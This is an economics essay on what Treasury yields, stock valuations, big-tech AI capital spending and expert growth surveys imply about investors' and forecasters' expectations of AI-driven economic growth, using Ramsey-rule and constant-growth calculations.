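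The difference between the two groups is well established for nominal yields (p-values below 0.01). The rise around open-weight releases is less certain on its own (p-values of 0.04 to 0.08), and in some of Björkegren's checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend.

When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, the average effect on yields is close to zero, so the results don't imply that three years of AI progress made investors far more pessimistic about growth. But the different effects of open and closed releases are hard to explain, because the models use much the same technology.

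One possible explanation is that open-weight models encourage many more companies to invest in their own AI systems, and these companies have to borrow. Another is that open-weight models spread the gains beyond the few firms that benefit from closed models, so more people would expect to be richer after an open-weight release and would save less. That would fit Maresca's model fairly well.

Björkegren also considers whether capability or country of origin could explain the pattern, since open-weight models tend to be less capable and many are Chinese. Yields responded in much the same way to stronger and weaker models, and to Chinese and other open-weight models.

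Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecast dates closer and those that pushed them back, although such a difference is the central result of the 2026 study. Mixing open and closed models may have hidden it. Among closed models alone, yields seem to have fallen more when the dates moved closer, but the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fall around releases that brought the dates closer, but the result is less statistically significant.

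### Falls within a rising trend

The US 30-year real yield rose by about a percentage point over the same period, so any falls around releases were smaller than the rises at other times.

PIMCO did a simpler calculation using the 5y5y real forward rate, which has risen by about 100 basis points since January 2023. The rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on the 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model, so it rose by about 200 basis points on all other days combined.

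If the rate typically moves by 6 basis points a day, its total change over 43 random days would be less than 40 basis points in either direction about two-thirds of the time. A fall of 100 basis points would be unusual but possible. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to lower term premiums. That half is probably better explained by safer government debt, or by nervous households looking for somewhere safe to put their savings, than by lower growth expectations.

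### The AI scare of October 2026

In October 2026, yields fell on news about whether anyone could make enough money from AI, whereas a model release is news about what AI can do.

The trouble began with CoreWeave, which Phillips and Peck (2026) describe in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* as an early warning sign for AI investments. Its shares fell by more than 17% on 14 October, according to 许 in *科技股暴跌、美债避险交易卷土重来？*. A bond that CoreWeave had sold at full price four months earlier was trading below 78 cents on the dollar, and the cost of insuring its debt implied a 63% chance of default within five years.

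Long-term Treasury yields rose on that day's inflation figures, then fell back nearly as far. The sharp fall in the 30-year yield described earlier came the next day. Over the week to 16 October, the 10-year yield fell from 5.24% to 5.09% while the Nasdaq-100, an index of mostly technology shares, lost 5.5%, according to EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026). Some funds that had bet against Treasuries cut back those bets, which may have made yields fall further. But yields didn't rebound at once, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Diverge as Investors Weigh AI Funding Risks* (2026) reports that the 10-year yield was still 5.11% on 21 October.

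Yardeni thinks investors lowered their forecasts of economic growth because they feared that AI investment would slow. He cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-centre operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to earn a healthy return but are likely to receive only $3.6 trillion.

许 reports that strategists at Bank of America saw a pattern. On 8 October, news that OpenAI's revenue forecast was about $20 billion lower than investors expected had also pushed technology shares down and pulled Treasury yields back from that morning's high. Two episodes in a month are weak evidence, especially since long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell again in early November.

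The October fall in yields is hard to reconcile with the fiscal explanation, under which bad news about AI should raise yields. Yields may have fallen because investors wanted somewhere safe to put their money. But Lustig shows that since 2022 Treasury bonds and shares have tended to lose value together, so a fall in share prices may no longer send investors into Treasuries.

Yields have fallen both when forecasters thought AI was advancing faster and when investors feared that the AI boom was ending. Changes in expected growth alone should not produce both falls, but borrowing could explain the difference. By the spring of 2026, analysts were partly blaming AI companies' debts for a rise in the 30-year nominal yield to its highest level since 2007, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). A threat to that borrowing should lower yields,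 and an impressive new model might now raise them by encouraging companies to borrow more for data centres. The release studies can't yet show whether this has happened, because most of the dates they examine are from before the borrowing took off in autumn 2025.

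## What share prices and AI investment imply about growth

The obvious objection to calling investors sceptical is that they pay high prices for AI companies, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected little from AI.

Whether US share prices are high depends on the measure. On 5 November 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies cost 17.7 times the profits analysts expected over the next twelve months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The ten-year average is 19.1. The ratio had fallen because profit forecasts rose by 34% during the year, while prices rose by 7%. But the Shiller CAPE ratio, which divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, was near 39. That is more than double its long-run mean, according to The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026).

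Shares are therefore expensive compared with past profits but not compared with the profits that analysts expect within a year. Those forecasts are for 2027, not 2050, and they may be too high. MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) points out that analysts have tended to overestimate the next year's profits.

### Growth and the discount rate

To get a long-range forecast from a share price, analysts often use the constant-growth formula:

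price = D / (r − g)

D is next year's dividend, g is the yearly rate at which dividends grow forever, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. The discount rate is the safe interest rate plus the equity premium. The formula adds up the present values of all future dividends, each of which is (1 + g) / (1 + r) times the one before. If a share will pay $2 next year, its dividends grow by 2% a year and investors require a 6% return, the share is worth $2 / (0.06 − 0.02), or $50.

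Faster growth raises g, but under the Ramsey rule it also raises the safe interest rate by σ times the extra growth. Suppose AI makes both dividends and consumption grow by 3% a year instead of 2%, and the equity premium stays the same.

| Response of the discount rate | r | g | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 3% | $67 |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.5% | 3% | $57 |
| σ = 1 | 7% | 3% | $50 |
| σ = 2 | 8% | 3% | $40 |

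In an appendix to their 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish say it is futile to look for AI forecasts in share prices, partly for this reason. They cite the economist John Cochrane, who argues that in practice faster growth lowers share prices, as in the bottom row. They add that a company that built transformative AI might not be listed on a stock exchange, or a government might nationalise it.

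A commenter on the appendix replied that chipmakers' shares are still informative when compared with the rest of the market. Most chipmakers are listed, and a higher interest rate affects every company, so the comparison removes much of the rate's effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether investors expect chipmakers to do well. But it doesn't show how fast investors expect the economy to grow, because a few companies can become much more profitable without much growth elsewhere.

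### Profits without a boom

Share prices can rise even if the economy doesn't grow. Suppose companies make $10 of profit on $100 of output. If AI lets them produce the same output with $2 less in wages, their profits rise by 20%, and share prices also rise by about 20% if investors expect the saving to last. Axios' *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (2025) argues that real companies could justify their high share prices this way, by cutting jobs.

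AI can also move profits between companies. If a chatbot takes advertising revenue from a search engine, the chatbot's owner gains value and the search engine's owner loses it. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Google's owner, Alphabet, lost almost $500 billion of market value in late October after its advertising revenue grew at the slowest rate in five quarters. It says AI is starting to compete with the technology companies' traditional sources of income.

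### Shares as insurance

Some people may buy AI shares because they fear a boom. Axios reports that several of its sources joked about investing as a hedge against losing their livelihoods.

Chen's model shows how much this motive could matter. Each year there is a small chance of an "AI singularity", which raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI shares become 3.2 times as large, while dividends on other shares grow by only 20%. Because the household is poorer and strongly dislikes risk, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to it as before. A small chance of such an event therefore adds a lot to the price of AI shares.

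| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a 20% risk that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If the economy has a 1% chance each year of jumping by 50%, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends. Yet that chance adds only half a percentage point a year to the economy's expected growth, and the household expects to lose from the jump.

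Most of the extra price would disappear if the household could also buy shares in privately held AI companies, so the premium should shrink as those companies go public. The evidence that real investors act on this motive is weak. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster profit growth explains part of the difference.

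### How much AI companies are spending

Investment might be better evidence of optimism than share prices, since managers have to commit money they could have kept. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. A decade ago the figure was $31 billion, according to *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026).

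This spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. By the end of September, Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

Analysts have underestimated how fast AI investment would grow. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, they expected it to grow by about 20% that year, but it grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs.

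Few other companies are making similar investments. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no clear link between how much a company uses AI and how much it invests in buildings and equipment, probably because most companies rent AI from the few that build data centres. Spending on data centres therefore reflects the beliefs of a handful of management teams and the people who finance them.

### From spending to a growth forecast

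Wachter and Wachter calculate how productive AI would have to become to justify this spending. They add Oracle to the four companies above and estimate 2027 spending from contracts and leases the companies have already signed.

| Year | Spending by the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
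| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The percentages overstate AI investment's share of the American economy, because the spending is worldwide and includes things like Amazon's warehouses. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment within the United States at just under $600 billion in 2026, or about 1.8% of GDP. That is still more than the roughly 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s.

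In the model, a company keeps adding AI equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its cost. That cost is 40 cents a year, which is a 15% return for investors plus 25% depreciation, since the equipment lasts about four years. If AI becomes more productive, the company buys more equipment until its stock has grown by the same factor as productivity. The growth in the stock can therefore be used to infer how much more productive managers believe AI has become.

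Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, the stock was then worth 155 / 0.25, or $620 billion. If productivity jumps by a factor m, the companies have to expand the stock to 620 × m in the first year and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, so

2,452 = 620 × (m − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m

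which gives m of about 2.7. This applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3% of output before the boom, so GDP ends up only about 5% larger than it would have been without AI.

The larger forecasts come from assuming that more booms of the same size will follow. Wachter and Wachter put the chance of a further boom at 50% in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, citing the wide range of AI forecasts.

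| Scenario | Further booms | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Some industry leaders expect even more. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners. Wachter and Wachter estimate that such systems would add $52 trillion a year to output, which would require about one more boom than their singularity scenario allows.

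The paper uses share prices to estimate growth after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. Adding an assumed equity premium of 5% to the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% gives a discount rate of roughly 8%. In the constant-growth formula, the dividend yield equals the discount rate minus the dividend growth rate, so these figures imply that dividends grow by about 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of a boom that multiplies productivity by 2.7, a 170% increase, would also produce average growth of about 7%.

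The whole economy would approach that rate only once AI made up nearly all of it. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, or about one percentage point a year. Outcomes range from 5% at the 10th percentile to 58% at the 90th. If two more booms occur by 2030, the average is 231%, with a range of 58% to 440% between the same percentiles. The averages are higher than typical outcomes because there is a 44% chance of no boom between 2030 and 2050.

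### How much the spending reveals

The 7% growth forecast hardly depends on how much the five companies spent. If they had spent half as much, the same calculation would give booms that multiply productivity by 1.6 instead of 2.7. To match the share prices, Wachter and Wachter would then need to assume about a 12% chance of a boom each year, and their forecast for long-run growth would still be 7%.

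Implied dividend growth depends heavily on the equity premium, which nobody can observe. It falls to 4.6% if the premium is 3% instead of 5%, and to 2.6% if the premium is 1%, in which case no AI boom is needed to explain share prices. Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, similarly treats high valuations as a sign that shares will earn less over the long term, but not that a crash is imminent.

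The calculation also leaves out share buybacks, through which American companies return a lot of money to shareholders. If buybacks equaled 1.5% of the market's value each year, total payouts would need to grow only about 5.5% a year, even with a premium of 5%.

The 5% gain in GDP is calculated from the spending, so it is the better-supported forecast. It is still uncertain because over 40% of the spending in the calculation is an estimate for 2027, for which none of the companies had published a budget. That estimate has held up well so far. Amazon and Alphabet have said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald expects the four largest spenders to reach about $1 trillion, close to the $985 billion that Wachter and Wachter assumed for them. The assumed depreciation rate matters more. If AI equipment and buildings lose 15% of their value a year instead of 25%, the implied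 jump in productivity falls from 2.7 to 2.2.

Rivalry is a more serious problem. If a market will be worth $15 billion and two companies each believe they have an 80% chance of winning all of it, each is willing to spend up to $12 billion. Together they may spend $24 billion, which is more than the market is worth. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that AI companies may be in such a race. They repeat the calculation for each company separately and get jumps ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. But this doesn't remove the problem, because each company may still be counting on customers that its rivals also expect to win. A company might also invest only to protect its existing profits, in which case its spending implies no growth.

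Even if managers are right, they are mostly looking a few years ahead. About 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that its cloud business could reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. That is a huge sum for one company, but it isn't a forecast of explosive economic growth. Fitzgerald, who counts how often companies mention superintelligence when they report their results, found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet.

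### Whether shares, investment and bonds can all be right

If investors were sure of steady 7% growth, share prices and bond yields would be inconsistent with each other. With ρ of 1% and σ of 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate of 8%, but the actual 30-year yield is about 3%. Matching that yield would require a σ below 0.3, which is outside the usual range.

The contradiction disappears if the 7% is an average over booms that may never happen. In the earlier table of Wachter and Wachter's results, such growth raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point when risk aversion is 3. If AI stayed at 8% of output, the rise would be less than 0.2 points. The 50% odds for 2029 and 2030 should have a larger but brief effect. By the same formula, with AI at 8% of output, they would raise one-year real rates by about 2.5 points in each of those years. That would add half a point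 to a ten-year yield and less than 0.2 points to a thirty-year one. Both yields have risen by more than that since the end of 2022.

Share prices, investment and bond yields could also all be justified without a long-run boom. Investors may expect AI to make a few companies very profitable over the next several years, partly at the expense of workers and other companies, while the economy grows only slightly faster than before. The companies' spending could then pay off before the equipment wears out. If dividends and buybacks together return 2.5% a year and grow 2% a year after inflation, shares earn about 4.5% a year after inflation. That is about 1.5 percentage points more than 30-year TIPS yield. This reward for risk is low by past standards, but investors might accept it.

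## What economists, AI experts and forecasters predict

Inferring a growth forecast from a bond yield or a share price requires assumptions about σ, the equity premium and much else. Asking people what they expect is simpler, but survey respondents, unlike investors, don't lose money if they are wrong.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest worked on AI policy. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The survey took eight hours on average.

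The median economist expects US output to grow by 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. That is barely above the 2.4% average of the past five years, but higher than most government and private forecasts. Eight of the nine forecasts for 2025–2029 are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the other, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. Karger and colleagues put the typical long-run forecast at 1.7%, although the two they show for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. Over 25 years, growth of 2.5% instead of 1.7% would make the economy about 22% larger.

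### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents also gave the odds that each of three descriptions would best match AI at the end of 2030. The table shows the average answers.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
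| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving anywhere that people can | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |

The scenarios describe what AI could do, not how widely people use it. AI counts as having an ability only if it can use it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Someone could therefore expect the rapid scenario and still expect regulation or habit to keep AI out of most workplaces for years.

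Respondents then forecast growth overall and in each scenario. The last column gives the range that the typical respondent considers 80% likely.

| Group | Overall, 2045–2049 | If rapid, 2025–2029 | If rapid, 2045–2049 | 80% range, if rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
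| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Even if machines can do most human work better than people by 2030, the median economist expects growth somewhat below the 4.1% average of 1951–1973, though growth per person could still be faster than it was then. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is well above post-war growth rates but far below 30%.

The economists' written explanations are mostly about why AI might take a long time to raise growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts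 for 2030 expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has so far had only a small effect on total productivity, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has older causes. This is consistent with the first group's view, but it is weak evidence against the second group's because both would expect a small effect at this stage.

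### Disagreement about the economy or about AI

People can disagree about growth in 2050 because they expect AI to develop differently or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement about how AI will develop matters more, but Karger and colleagues find that disagreement about its effects does.

The method splits the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into parts. Suppose two economists both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If they instead agree on the odds, but one expects 2% growth in every scenario and the other 3%, their forecasts differ by a full point. The variance also includes each economist's own uncertainty.

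| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the odds of the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effect on the economy is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about the odds of rapid AI progress, but both are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty.

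But the ratio depends heavily on how much difference economists think rapid progress would make. By the formula that Karger and colleagues use, the last row is

variance of the odds × (extra growth from rapid progress)²

and their results imply average extra growth of about one point for 2025–2029. If the economists expected five points instead, the same disagreement about the odds would count 25 times as much. It would then be about half as large as the disagreement within scenarios. Among people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI, the date of its arrival could easily be the main thing to argue about.

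The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it misses any disagreement about which of the two is more likely. If respondents imagined different kinds of AI under the label "rapid", the calculation would also count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have done this but doubt that it happened often, because most written answers that departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, with faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

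### Who answered, and what the medians hide

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, of whom 147 finished the survey. They removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting their answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for respondents being unusually willing to spend eight hours on questions about AI. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of especially well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

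The experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for insightful explanations, but not for accurate forecasts. The survey also prominently showed past data next to each question. Karger and colleagues suggest this may have kept answers too close to history.

Economists and AI experts differ much more at the optimistic end than at the median. A quarter of AI experts give an overall forecast of at least 5.5% a year for the late 2040s, and a quarter expect at least 10% in the rapid scenario. The corresponding figures for economists are 3.0% and 4.5%.

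The scenarios also describe AI only as of 2030. Someone who expects AI to overtake people in 2033 has to choose the slow or moderate scenario, although the economy of 2050 would depend far more on what happened after 2030. The AI experts' median forecast for the late 2040s is 4.0% even if progress by 2030 is only moderate, so many of them probably expect AI to keep improving quickly after that.

### Later surveys

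Nearly all of the answers came before the AI models released in 2026, and people had already been underestimating AI by then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious.

A second survey, run from 9 February to 2 March 2026, used a shorter version of the same questions with 231 other experts and new panels of superforecasters and the public. It was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. Karger and colleagues compare the results in an appendix. All the figures below are medians, so the odds in the second column are lower than the averages given earlier.

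| Group | Chance of rapid progress: main survey | LEAP | Overall growth, 2045–2049: main survey | LEAP | Growth if rapid, 2045–2049: main survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

The LEAP economists consider rapid progress twice as likely as respondents to the other survey did, but they expect growth to be only half a percentage point higher. Different people answered the two surveys, so the higher forecasts may not mean that anyone became more optimistic.

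In October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 80% of each group it surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic argued that US output could reach $44 trillion by then under conditions resembling a singularity. Reaching that level from today's roughly $32 trillion would take growth of about 8% a year, or less in real terms if the $44 trillion includes inflation.

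The same month, the Financial Times asked 94 economists about the G20, a group of large economies. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that 54% expected many or nearly all of these economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. The question didn't specify the size of the gain, so respondents who expected an extra half a percentage point of growth and those who expected ten points could give the same answer.

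Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports on another Financial Times survey of macroeconomists, dated 30 November. Respondents expected continued growth, and their most common forecast for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later. They considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of that recession.

*AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a wager on whether US output per person will rise by 15% in a single year before the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20% chance. One wager is weak evidence of what most people believe, but the median economist in the main survey gave only a 10% chance that growth in 2025–2029 would average more than 4%.

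### The AI Futures Project

The most dramatic recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather use AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

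Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast in August, they had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%.

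They then extrapolate several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Most of these simple projections put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gives a median of February 2027 when they fit it to the estimate of 1.7, and a later date when they also fit it to the slower pace of May 2026.

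The group's forecasts have moved a lot in a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. That spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, moved the dates only slightly earlier. Three months later, the group thought that AI would probably replace the best researchers within about a year. The forecasts could change again, especially since the latest revision depends so much on one uncertain estimate.

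### A poll about interest rates

In February 2026, the Clark Center (2026) asked a panel of academic economists how the AI boom would affect the neutral real interest rate "over the next two years". Robeco's *Divergent* reports that nearly 60% expected a negligible effect. A press report quoted in American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* describes that effect as a reduction of less than 0.2 percentage points. The poll attracted attention because Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would allow lower rates.

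Because the poll is limited to two years, it provides almost no evidence about 30-year bonds. In the Ramsey rule, a short-term rate depends on growth over the same short period, so an economist who expects a boom in the 2040s could reasonably answer "negligible".

It does give some evidence about the next few years. Cotra's estimates imply a 2% chance that transformative AI arrives in each year until 2030. If σ is 1, and arrival brings a 15% risk of extinction and otherwise 30% growth, that chance would add about 0.7 percentage points to a one-year real rate. Most of the panel evidently expect much less.

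Borrowing to build data centres could also raise the neutral rate, even without a boom in output. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, points out that spending by the five largest investors in data centres may soon equal about a fifth of all US private investment.

### Capability, output and rates

These groups are forecasting different things.

| Forecasters | Forecast of | Period | Main result |
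|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | What AI can do | Before 2028 | 35% to 65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | US output | 2045–2049 | Growth of 2.5% a year |
| AI experts in the same survey | US output | 2045–2049 | Growth of 3.0% a year |
| Clark Center panel | The neutral real rate | Two years from February 2026 | Nearly 60% expect a negligible effect |

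An economist could consistently agree with every row by believing that AI will soon outperform experts but that the economy will take decades to absorb it. Karger and colleagues came close to testing this view with their rapid scenario. They asked economists to assume very capable AI, and the economists still forecast only 3.5% growth.

### From survey answers to bond yields

Karger and colleagues did not ask about interest rates, but the Ramsey rule can roughly convert growth forecasts into interest rates. The calculations below are illustrative and use ρ of 1% and σ of 1, as before.

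The rule uses growth in consumption per person, but the economists forecast growth in total output. If consumption grows as fast as output, the difference between the two is population growth, which can be estimated from the economists' other answers. For the late 2040s, they expect both total output and output per hour to grow by 2.5% a year, so total hours worked stay flat. They also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall by about 0.2% a year. If each worker's hours don't change, the adult population must grow by about 0.2% a year to keep total hours flat, which leaves growth per person of about 2.3%.

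| Forecast, if it held for thirty years | Total growth | Growth per person | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical official forecast | 1.7% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| AI experts, overall | 3.0% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Economists, certain of rapid progress | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| AI experts, certain of rapid progress | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.1% |

The economists' growth forecast is 0.8 points higher than the official one, which translates into an interest rate 0.8 points higher. Subtracting the same population growth from both forecasts doesn't change this difference. But if the economists expected more immigration than the official forecasters did, part of their extra growth would come from extra people, and that part should not raise interest rates.

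The actual 30-year real yield of about 3% lies between the first two rows, but this is not good evidence of a close match because the term premium alone could be larger than the difference between them. The result also depends on σ. If σ is between 0.5 and 2, the same 0.8 points of growth could correspond to between 0.4 and 1.6 points of yield.

#### A small chance of rapid progress

Hardly any economist is certain of rapid progress. For economists, a 14% chance of growth one percentage point higher adds about 0.14 points to the yield by simple multiplication, or 0.12 points by the formula that weights each future by the value of money in it, if the extra growth lasts thirty years. For the AI experts, a 16% chance of growth 2.3 points higher adds 0.37 points by simple multiplication and 0.28 by the full formula. Adding these amounts to the table would count the chance of rapid progress twice,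 because the overall forecasts already include it.

By the shortcut formula, a 14% chance of rapid progress can add at most 0.5 percentage points to a 30-year yield, even if that progress would make the bond's payment worthless through extinction or unlimited wealth. An economist who puts the odds at 14% could therefore think that rapid AI progress would transform the world beyond recognition and still have little reason to avoid bonds.

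#### The typical household

The conversion changes a lot if bond buyers expect to do worse than average. The same economists expect the median household's income, after inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $93,175 in 2050, only about 0.5% a year. In the rapid scenario it reaches $100,000, or 0.8% a year. They also expect workers' share of national income to fall from 55% to 50%, or to 45% in the rapid scenario. They expect the richest tenth of households to own more of the country's wealth.

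A household would lend at a real interest rate of 1.5% if its consumption grows by 0.5% a year, and at 1.8% if it grows by 0.8%. On these numbers, rapid progress raises the interest rate by 1.0 percentage points if bond prices reflect the average person's prospects, but by only 0.3 points if they reflect the median household's. This is a mild version of the unequal boom in Maresca's 2026 model.

The income forecasts may be too low to take literally. Output per person would rise by about 85% over the same 27 years, so for the income forecasts to be right, almost all of the gains would have to go to richer households. Some respondents probably extended the past trend of each series without checking whether their answers were consistent.

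#### From capability to yields

To turn the AI Futures Project's forecast into a forecast of economic growth, we have to assume what happens to growth once AI beats top experts. We assume either a 35% or a 65% chance that AI does so at the end of 2027, and that growth per person otherwise stays at 2%.

| Effect on growth | Rise in 10-year real yield, 35% chance | Rise in 10-year real yield, 65% chance |
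|---|---|---|
| One point faster, as economists expect from rapid progress | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 30% a year | 3.7 points | 8.6 points |

The effect in the first row would be hard to detect in a yield that has moved by more than half a percentage point since July. The effect in the second would more than double the 2.95% that 10-year TIPS paid on 3 December, and any risk of extinction would raise the yield further. The low yield therefore contradicts Lifland and colleagues' forecast of what AI will be able to do only if that forecast is combined with the belief that such AI would quickly bring explosive growth or extinction. Even then, it shows only that investors disagree, and they could be wrong.

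The median economist and the median AI expert also forecast growth that is comfortably consistent with bond yields, given the uncertainty about premiums and σ. For the optimistic quarter of AI experts, whether the forecasts fit depends on σ. Someone who expects growth to rise steadily from 3.2% now to 5.5% in the late 2040s expects an average of roughly 4.2% per person. That implies a 30-year real yield of about 5.2% if σ is 1, well above the actual yield, but 3.1% if σ is 0.5, almost exactly the actual yield.

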